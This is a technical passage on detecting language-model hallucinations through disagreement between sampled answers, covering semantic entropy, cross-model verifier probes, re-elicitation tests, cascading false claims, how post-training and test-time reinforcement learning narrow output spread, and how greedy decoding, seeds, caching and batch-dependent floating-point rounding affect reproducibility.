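Semantic entropy's low score on the repeated errors is to be expected, because the researchers chose those errors for agreement between samples, which is what semantic entropy measures. Its score on them has to be near or below 0.5. If every repeated error has an entropy of 0 and 20% of right answers show some disagreement, those right answers look more suspect than any of the errors, and the AUROC is 0.40. The 0.88 overstates the method's performance for the same reason, since that subset contains only errors with some disagreement. A set with equal numbers of both kinds of error would give an AUROC of about 0.67.

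The other rows are more informative, although a low score for log-probability is also partly built in, since an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability. *P*(True), which here involves asking the model whether its one answer is true, and the probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, don't compare samples, yet both still did worse on repeated errors. Most of these detectors are worse at distinguishing errors from knowledge when the model always makes the same error than when it makes an error only now and then.

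The low temperature of 0.5 also makes some errors look more stable than they are. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.80 at temperature 1 and has only one alternative, the wrong answer has a 40% chance of appearing in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. The count therefore includes some errors that sampling at a higher temperature would have caught.

### Asking a second model

Models often repeat different mistakes. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. On most of the rest, comparing the two models' answers could reveal an error that comparing Qwen's samples alone cannot.

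The simplest way to use this is to sample answers from both models and measure how often they agree, as the two-model version of SAC3 does. Tan and colleagues estimate that such methods need 10 to 20 extra answers per question, which they consider too slow for live use. The second model also raises false alarms, because it makes mistakes too. Suppose a model gives 1,000 unanimous answers, 100 of them wrong. A second model repeats 10 of the errors and contradicts the other 90, but it also contradicts 180 of the 900 right answers. Only one alarm in three is then correct, but only 10 of the 730 answers that pass are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 1.4%.

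The **cross-model probe** of Tan and colleagues avoids the extra answers. The second model, called the verifier, doesn't answer the question. It reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on labelled examples turns the verifier's activations at the last token into an error score. The program combines this score with the score from the first model's own probe:

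$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{model}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The researchers set the weight *λ*, which lies between 0 and 1, to the value that worked best on separate validation questions. On repeated errors, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from the other dataset. The method works on a single greedy answer and needs only one pass through the verifier.

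The gain could come from the verifier's different training or from its greater knowledge. A comparison of four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions suggests that both contribute. The 7B model's own probe scored 0.825 on repeated errors.

| Verifier | Weight *λ* | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
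| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The 3B models probably contain less knowledge than the model they check, yet they improved the result, and the one from a different family improved it more. This supports the idea that a different training history helps. With the 72B verifier, however, the best weight was 1, so the combined detector used only the verifier's signal. Anyone who can run a 72B model for every answer might do better to ask it the original question instead. A practical advantage of a weight of 1 is that the operator needs only the first model's text, not its activations.

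Comparing answers with a second model doesn't help when both models share the misconception, and Ding found signs that commercial models often do. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (67%). Given how often each model picked each letter, chance would produce about 31% matches. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were similar, with 10 matches out of 14. Claude Opus 4.7 had 6 out of 12, too few to rule out chance. All four models got the same six questions wrong, though a faulty answer key could explain some of those.

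These rates are much higher than 9.6%, but the two studies measured different things. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model answered correctly. A multiple-choice question also has only three wrong answers to agree on, whereas a trivia question has thousands. Even so, two companies' models could learn a popular false date in question C from the same web pages. Agreement between models is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between samples, but either can result from an error learned in training.

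### Errors that survive every rewording

Sampling changes only the random draw. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a stricter test that also changes the prompt. When a model answers a question wrongly, their **re-elicitation test** asks whether any equivalent prompt produces the right answer. They used 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions such as "Output only the answer", and five decoding settings, greedy decoding among them. The results sort wrong answers into three classes:

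- If at least one variant produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion".
- If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the class is "expressed uncertainty", which they don't count as hallucination.
- If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the error is a "confabulation".

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

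"Confabulation" causes more trouble, because Kim and colleagues use it in nearly the opposite sense to the *Nature* paper, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both. They take it from clinical writing, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false stories, and they apply it to errors that no change of prompt corrects. Some familiar examples show where the two uses conflict:

| Behaviour | *Nature* paper (2024) | Re-elicitation test (2026) |
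|---|---|---|
| The answer varies and is sometimes right (the target of sotorasib) | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The answer varies and is never right (the function of STARD10) | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Resampling repeats the error, but rewording corrects it (whether 3691 is prime) | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The same error survives every rewording (question C) | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

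The uses overlap only in the second row. The older sense is still in use. In 2026, Li and Du described confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* avoids the word "confabulation", partly because it makes models sound human, and uses "randomness" and "prompt-agnostic errors" instead. It is clearest to keep "confabulation" for arbitrary errors and to call the classes in the 2026 test recoverable and persistent errors.

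Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With ten variants per question, 62% of errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, persistent errors fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A single "I don't know" among the variants is enough to move a question out of the persistent class, so a user who asks once may still get a confident wrong answer.

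"Recoverable" is a generous label too, because Kim and colleagues treat a right answer under any variant as evidence that the model has access to the fact. They checked that the paraphrases gave no hints, but a model could still guess right by luck. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each of 30 independent attempts will succeed at least once 79% of the time. For the typical recoverable error, only 13% of the variants produced the right answer with Llama and 17% with Gemma. Some of these cases probably reflect knowledge that the original wording failed to bring out, and others are probably guesses like those on question A.

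The same study re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, SelfCheckGPT among them. The seven detectors that rely on some measure of uncertainty missed the following shares of each class:

| Class of wrong answer | No invitation to say "I don't know" | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent errors | 34% | 50% |
| Recoverable errors | 36% | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23% | 31% |

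The detectors were best at flagging answers to questions on which the model sometimes abstains anyway. A benchmark that counts these answers as hallucinations makes a detector look more useful than it is. The few persistent errors left after the invitation are hard to catch, as the 50% result shows, though methods varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Without the invitation, the detectors found persistent errors about as easily as recoverable ones. This is consistent with the results of Tan and colleagues, because a persistent error need not be the same in every sample. If a model invents a different function for STARD10 each time, it is always wrong, but its samples disagree, so semantic entropy can flag the error.

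The classes differed more in how easily the methods could correct them. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected and 2 to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of persistent errors. Part of the gap between recoverable and persistent errors follows from the definitions, because a recoverable error is one for which the model has already produced the right answer under some prompt. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original prompt. Either way, the practical advice is to try a few rewordings first, because they often take less effort than a search, and to look the fact up if they don't help.

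### How one false claim leads to the next

In a long text, an arbitrary error can lead to others that the model makes with more confidence, because the model continues from its own mistakes. Suppose that a history of the theatre in question A begins by saying that it opened in 1921, a year to which the model gave a probability of only 0.10. The next sentences have to fit that date, so the model may go on to write, with high probability, that the theatre's architect had served in the First World War. The probabilities for that sentence would not show that the model had invented this detail.

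Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this process by comparing a model *M* with a larger model *O*. For each possible next token *x*, the difference between them is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\delta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

with averages weighted by *M*'s probabilities. The mean measures the overall gap between the two models. The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly that gap falls across the tokens that *M* might choose. Neither can be calculated from *M* alone. On question B, a larger model with the same probabilities gives a mean and a variance of 0. On question C, a larger model that gives the right year 0.97 and the wrong one 0.03 produces a mean of 3.27 and a variance of 1.41. *M*'s own entropy is 0.13 in both cases.

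In texts generated by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, *M*'s entropy, the gap and the risk all jumped at the first unsupported claim. The entropy then fell halfway back within one token, while the gap and the risk took roughly three to five tokens to do so. *M*'s own probabilities therefore soon indicated high confidence again, although the larger model's assessment of the text still differed.

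Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy for each unsupported claim, using 25 samples per prompt. A version of Claude with web search labeled each claim as supported or unsupported. The last two columns of the table cover only texts that contained both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of some topics being harder than others.

| Qwen3 model | Entropy, first unsupported claim | Entropy, those directly after it | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported one |
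|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 74% | 80% |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 48% | 68% |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 39% | 60% |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 29% | 50% |

Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first ones, and there were nearly four times as many later claims. A detector with one fixed threshold would therefore tend to catch the first false claim in a run and miss more of the later ones. This is better for a reader than the reverse, because a flag on the first claim is a reason to check the rest of the passage.

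An unsupported claim also made another one more likely, by a factor that grew from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the 8B model. The paper's title overstates what this means for larger models. On one set of prompts, Qwen3-32B's error rate rose by about 153% from the start of a text to the end, compared with 14% for Qwen3-0.6B. But the larger model was still far more accurate at the end, because its error rate rose from 11% to roughly 28%, while the smaller model's rose from 63% to roughly 72%.

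False claims could also cluster because some parts of a subject are harder than others, even if no false claim causes the next. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti used the larger model to reduce the risk during writing while keeping the average gap fixed. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the text by 35 to 74% across six models from three families. Increasing the risk brought no such benefit in the Qwen and OLMo models, which supports a causal role. The reductions are upper limits because Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

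A narrower test, which changed only the words between two consecutive unsupported claims, is less convincing. The change prevented the second unsupported claim in 21 to 60% of cases, but the test used only texts in which that claim had been unsupported, so resampling without the change would also have prevented some. With Qwen3-8B, a claim that follows an unsupported one is also unsupported about half the time. Resampling alone might therefore have prevented about 50%, more than the 33 to 39% prevented by the change.

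An unsupported claim still makes another more likely under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token. In a smaller check on 32 prompts, it raised the chance of another by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The detector may be a second cause of the drop in semantic entropy. The 25 samples started from the original prompt, not from the text that already contained the first false claim. For each claim, a classifier labelled each sample as supporting it, contradicting it or neither, and the score was the entropy of the 25 labels. If the first claim is that the theatre opened in 1911, 10 samples might support it and 15 contradict it, for an entropy of 0.67. If a later claim is that a strike delayed the opening, probably none of the samples mentions a strike. All 25 labels are then "neither", and the entropy is 0, the same as if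 all 25 samples had supported the claim.

A different score would help to the extent that this explains the drop. SelfCheckGPT's prompted judge would give the strike the highest possible suspicion score, though it also penalises true details that the other samples omit.

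## How training changes what disagreement shows

Disagreement can reveal errors only if a model spreads its probability over more answers when it is less likely to be right. Most base models do this, although nobody trains them to. Post-training can weaken or strengthen the link between spread and accuracy, depending on what it rewards.

### Why a base model's spread tracks its accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues trace the link between a base model's confidence and its accuracy to the loss that text prediction minimises, the average negative log-probability of the training text. Suppose that on a large set of questions a base model gives its leading answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The loss on the choice between the leading answer and all others is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. If the model lowered that probability to 60%, the loss would fall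 to 0.673. This adjustment requires no new facts, only a rule for questions on which the model is 70% confident, so training should produce it. A model is calibrated when no simple adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

There is a full proof that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on them. The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn, but existing proofs cover only a weaker version of that claim. The adjustment must also be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could do this if the model can already predict how its own answers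 will be distributed, but they don't prove that training would produce that addition.

Tests by Nakkiran and colleagues support the overall account. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either one word or a full sentence. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

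The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. On question C, for example, a model lowers its loss by giving the popular wrong year a high probability, so the spread of its answers matches the training text even though the text is wrong.

### When a model cannot foresee its answer

Chain-of-thought prompting made calibrated base models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. If 30 of 50 samples agree and the other 20 give various other answers, the model's confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer is nearly certain to be correct.

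The theory predicts a failure here but not its direction. A model that solves a problem in steps usually cannot predict its result before it starts. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the spread of each model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where the add-on succeeded and poor where it failed, mainly with chain-of-thought. This did not happen when base models answered the same problems immediately.

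Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder, competition-style problems, so no single threshold would suit both.

### Why rewards narrow the spread

Much of post-training replaces the prediction loss with a reward. Suppose that, for question A, each year's chance of being right equals the model's probability for it. If a right answer earns one point, a model that samples from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 earns 0.30 points on average, while a model that always answers 1911 earns 0.40. The reward therefore favours a model that repeats its best guess, and its answers then agree as they would if it knew the answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise points out that maximising average reward can leave most of the probability on a single output.

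**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) has a similar effect through a different mechanism. It trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Alignment Paradox* that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two widens, however wide it already is. Training therefore pushes towards a wider gap, but this result doesn't establish how far a real training run will widen it.

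Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version after **supervised fine-tuning**, which continues next-token training on example conversations. A third version, also trained with DPO, was clearly miscalibrated. This is expected because only DPO replaces the next-token prediction loss with a different one.

### Confident errors after post-training

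Huang and colleagues measured the change on a larger scale. They asked five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned counterparts 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers entities of varying fame. They used greedy decoding and called an answer confident if its tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

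| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers that are wrong, base | Share of confident answers that are wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. Part of that increase is harmless, because the tuned models gave more confident answers of every kind, including correct ones. The last two columns account for this. When the base models were at least 95% confident, they were wrong about as often as their confidence implied, but the tuned models were wrong two to five times as often as theirs implied.

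The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one place and from 92 to 924 in another. Tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy in the main comparison but raises it in a breakdown by dataset. Poor marking does not explain the confident errors, since two annotators confirmed that 493 of a sample of 500 were real.

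When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from the prompts, about half of the rise remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in Llama 3 8B. These figures don't support their conclusion that the rise comes mostly from changes in the models' parameters and less from the chat format. The parameters clearly contribute to the rise, but so does the way an operator presents the question.

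They also followed one model, Tülu 3 8B, through each stage of its training. Here too the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

Output diversity starts to fall during supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same prediction loss as pretraining. One explanation is that this loss trains a model to match how varied its training text is. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a strong effect of this sort in Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models. They used sentence embeddings to measure how much 16 outputs per prompt differed on 15 tasks. The "Think" version lost 62%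 of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning texts from two other models. The "Instruct" version learned from more varied sources and lost 38% at the same stage, then another 23% in DPO. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily narrow a model's outputs much, and the choice of training data can matter as much as the method. A drop in diversity also doesn't necessarily make disagreement less useful as a sign of hallucination. Some diversity disappears because the model stops making mistakes, and diversity measures based on embeddings barely change when answers differ only in a date, such as 1911 versus 1912.

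### What the fall from 0.78 to 0.51 covers

Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers at temperature 0.7 for each confident error to see whether sampling could expose it. They report that 68.4% of these errors were rigid, meaning the samples kept repeating the same false answer. They also reported that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones, which would make it useless on nearly every deployed assistant.

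The paper does not state which questions the 0.78 and 0.51 figures cover. They appear in a passage about resampling confident errors, and the matching tables include only answers with a mean probability of at least 0.95. In one table, which covers 500 wrong and 500 right answers from each model, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.51 almost certainly describes the same high-probability answers. The source of the 0.78 is less clear because the base models made so few confident errors. It was computed from either a few dozen errors per model or a broader set of questions, and if the set was broader, the two figures are not comparable.

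A score near 0.5 is expected within that group because of how the answers were selected, as in Tan and colleagues' test on repeated errors. Very probable answers usually recur whether they are right or wrong. In the main comparison, confident errors made up 5% to 16% of the tuned models' errors, so the 0.51 figure leaves out most of their mistakes.

Semantic entropy still works on tuned models when measured over whole question sets. The *Nature* study obtained its average AUROC of 0.79 on chat and instruction-following models. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version of Mistral-7B-Instruct as Huang and colleagues and measured 0.79 on TriviaQA. Its marking favours the method, because it counted a question as correct only if at least half of 16 samples were right, and widely scattered samples can never meet that condition. *Diversity-Oriented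 Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) marked a separate low-temperature answer instead, and reported AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78 for three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, about 12% of wrong answers were identical in all ten samples, so most errors still showed some variation.

### Poor calibration with a good ranking

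A model can lose its calibration and keep its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a base model has 40% confidence in its guesses and 90% in its known facts, and is right at those rates. Post-training raises the confidences to 80% and 99% without changing the accuracy. The model is now badly overconfident, but disagreement still separates guesses from known facts well, because ten samples all agree on only 11% of the guesses and on 90% of the known facts.

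A model can also be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it is 70% confident on every question and right on 70% of them, its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5.

Sampling disagreement becomes worse at ranking answers if training narrows the output distribution far enough. For example, if the model's confidence rises to 99% on guesses and 99.9% on known facts, all ten samples agree on about 90% of the guesses and 99% of the known facts. The model's probabilities still rank the known facts above the guesses, but ten samples rarely show the difference.

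Yu and colleagues directly tested how much ordinary reinforcement learning disturbs the ranking. They trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, rewarding only correct answers, then measured the AUROC of semantic entropy on four datasets. The average went from 0.747 to 0.767 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.788 to 0.782 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.743 to 0.748 for Mistral-7B. These changes are small, but all three models had already gone through post-training before the experiment.

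### When training rewards agreement itself

Some training methods aim to remove disagreement between samples. In **test-time reinforcement learning**, a model practises on questions without known answers. A program samples many answers, treats the most common one as correct and rewards every sample that matches it. Accuracy often rises substantially. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained models across 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

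For question A, 1911 usually gets the most votes. The reward then raises its probability, so it wins the next vote by a wider margin. If 1911 is wrong, training has turned an arbitrary error into a repeated one. A limited sample can also give the most votes to an answer other than the model's most probable one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these errors from those in which the model's most probable answer is wrong. With 64 sampled answers to question A, another year would get more votes than 1911 about one time in six.

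Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems during test-time reinforcement learning in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters (*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*). The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and became more consistent on them. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. In Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the vote was still changing from step to step, but in only 3.3% after the vote settled. Problems whose vote settled on a wrong answer rarely recovered.

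The losses were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy fell on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's overall accuracy on that benchmark still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so its accuracy on some of those problems must have fallen without reaching zero. Lin and colleagues tracked accuracy and votes, not AUROC, so the effect on error detection is an inference. The inference is strong for problems where the model settled on a wrong answer, because its samples went from disagreeing to agreeing on that answer.

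They reduced the damage by giving less weight to rewards while the vote is unstable, giving common minority answers a small reward, and often skipping problems on which a contested vote has suddenly settled. This cut the share of problems with falling accuracy from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards the model's own confidence instead of using a vote, but this reward is also the same for a confident mistake as for a confident right answer.

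### Training that makes errors disagree

If known answers are available, a reward can do the opposite. Yu and colleagues add a second term to the usual reward for correctness:

$$\text{reward} = Q + \lambda\,[\,Q\,\hat{p} + (1-Q)(1-\hat{p})\,]$$

Here *Q* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *p̂* is the share of the other samples that give the same answer, and *λ* sets the weight of the new term. The term gives more reward to right answers that match the other samples and to wrong answers that don't. Suppose five of eight samples are wrong. The bracket equals 3/7 for each of the five if they all give the same answer, and 1 if they all give different answers.

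The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.834 for Llama, 0.868 for Qwen and 0.805 for Mistral. Average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of that achieved by training on correctness alone. AUROC rose most on HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, but it also rose on the other three datasets. On HotpotQA, eight samples from the trained Llama model gave a better AUROC than 32 from the original. Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the bracketed term alone, Llama's accuracy dropped to about 3%, since a model can earn most of that reward by giving a different wrong answer every time.

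The marking rule again inflates these scores, perhaps more after training than before, because training makes wrong answers more varied. It also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to state a confidence with each answer and penalises the squared difference between that confidence and the answer's correctness. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this method had average AUROCs of only 0.68 to 0.70, but they marked a single greedy answer for it. The method also trains only the stated confidence, not the spread of answers.

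Li and colleagues used a simpler method, fine-tuning models to express correct answers in many wordings. When a model could answer correctly, its samples varied only in wording, but when it could not, they tended to vary in meaning too. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.805, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same task reached 0.803, so the varied wording added almost nothing. The benefit was clearer for Llama 3 8B, where the AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.807 and ordinary fine-tuning brought no gain.

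Huang and colleagues instead modified DPO so that it stops widening the gap between a preferred and a rejected response once the gap reaches a ceiling, which is lower for prompts on which the original model was uncertain. Mistral-7B-Instruct made 1,615 confident errors before this training. After eight passes through the training data, it made 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling, which is 35% fewer. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4%. The ceiling therefore mostly prevented new errors rather than correcting existing ones. Agreement between five samples also detected errors among confident answers better with the ceiling, with an AUROC of 0.658 compared with 0.508 after standard DPO.

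### Why a higher temperature does not bring the signal back

Raising the temperature is much cheaper than retraining, and it can undo one kind of change exactly. If training had merely sharpened question A to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, as a temperature of 0.5 would, then sampling at a temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities. Real training changes some questions more than others. Huang and colleagues tested what temperature does to the confident answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct:

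| Temperature | Errors that persist | Samples with the right answer | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 0.528 |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 0.535 |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 0.548 |

More than half of the errors no longer persisted at a temperature of 1, but the AUROC barely changed, so the right answers must have become almost as unstable as the wrong ones. The same happened with Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC was 0.525 at that temperature.

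Karouzos and colleagues made the Olmo Think models answer without their reasoning steps, which cut accuracy on six tasks by 8 to 32% but did not restore the lost diversity. They conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights, and cite a 2025 finding by Verine and colleagues that temperature cannot recover diversity lost in training. Temperature applies the same rule to every distribution, so if training has given a guess the same probabilities as a known fact, the two remain identical at every temperature. Distinguishing them then requires further training or evidence from outside the samples.

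## Greedy decoding, deterministic serving and cached answers

An operator can also remove disagreement between sampled answers without retraining the model, by controlling how the server turns the model's probabilities into text. People tend to call every such arrangement "deterministic", but there are at least four kinds, and they differ in how likely a user is to see that the model was guessing.

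### Four ways to get the same answer twice

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. A fixed seed keeps the random draws but makes them repeatable, because a computer generates "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the starting number that determines the whole sequence. Deterministic serving removes differences caused by conditions on the server, such as how many other people are using it. A **response cache** stores an answer and sends the stored copy when someone asks the same thing again.

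| Arrangement | Model's answer distribution | Can repeating the request show disagreement? | Who can still measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Unchanged | No, apart from small numerical effects | Anyone who can raise the temperature or read the probabilities |
| Sampling with a fixed, recorded seed | Unchanged | Not with the same seed | Anyone who can change the seed |
| Deterministic serving | Unchanged except in the last digits | Only above temperature 0, with a new seed each time | Anyone who can set the temperature and the seed |
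| Response cache | Unchanged | No | Anyone who can bypass the cache |

An engineer who runs the model can undo all four. Someone typing into a chat window can usually undo none of them.

People confuse the second row with the first more often than any other. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an output as a random draw until the state of the random number generator is fixed, and as an ordinary function of its inputs afterwards. In the dart example from the first section, the seed determines in advance where every dart will land. On question A, the year 1911 covers the line from 0 to 0.40, 1912 from 0.40 to 0.70, 1909 from 0.70 to 0.90, and 1921 the rest. If seed 7 puts the dart at 0.62, the answer is 1912 every time, even though the model gives 1911 a higher probability.

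### What a lower temperature hides

Temperature removes the signal gradually. The table applies the temperature formula to question A:

| Temperature | 1911 | 1912 | 1909 | 1921 | Semantic entropy | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1.08 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 9% |
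| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The model computes the same logits in all four rows, giving 1911 a probability of 0.40 before temperature scaling. It has no more information about the theatre in the last row than in the first.

Someone who knows the temperature can undo the sharpening for one-token answers like these, but only with enough samples to estimate each year's share. At a temperature of 0.2, the year 1921 appears about once in 1,300 samples. At 0, every sample gives the most likely year, so the original probabilities can't be recovered.

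*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to label texts for distorted patterns of thinking. It measured a label's reliability by how often the label recurred across runs, so it avoided temperature 0 and ran the models at 0.5 and 0.7. With greedy decoding, a label would recur whether the text supported it strongly or only barely.

### Why temperature 0 still varies on an ordinary server

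On real servers, greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should give only one. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of models that build websites, compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. Some of this variation may come from the tools and websites that such agents use, which Hydari and Iqbal list as separate sources, but the model's own output can also change.

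The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in **floating-point** form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The sum therefore depends on the order of addition. Language models usually run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits, and every logit depends on sums with thousands of terms.

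Why the order changes from one request to the next is less obvious. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation, which is the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that thread timing plays no part when a model generates text. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The result for one row of a matrix did change when he multiplied that row alone instead of together with the 2,047 other rows.

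Those rows correspond to a server's **batch**, the group of requests from different users that it processes together for speed. When the batch is large, each core of the processor can handle whole sums alone. When it is small, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, hands them to several cores and combines the results. This changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits at different times. The server would produce the same logits again if it received all the same requests, but each user controls only their own.

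*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a single prompt on Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding. The output was the same when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. In a batch of 8 copies, the output differed starting at the 58th token.

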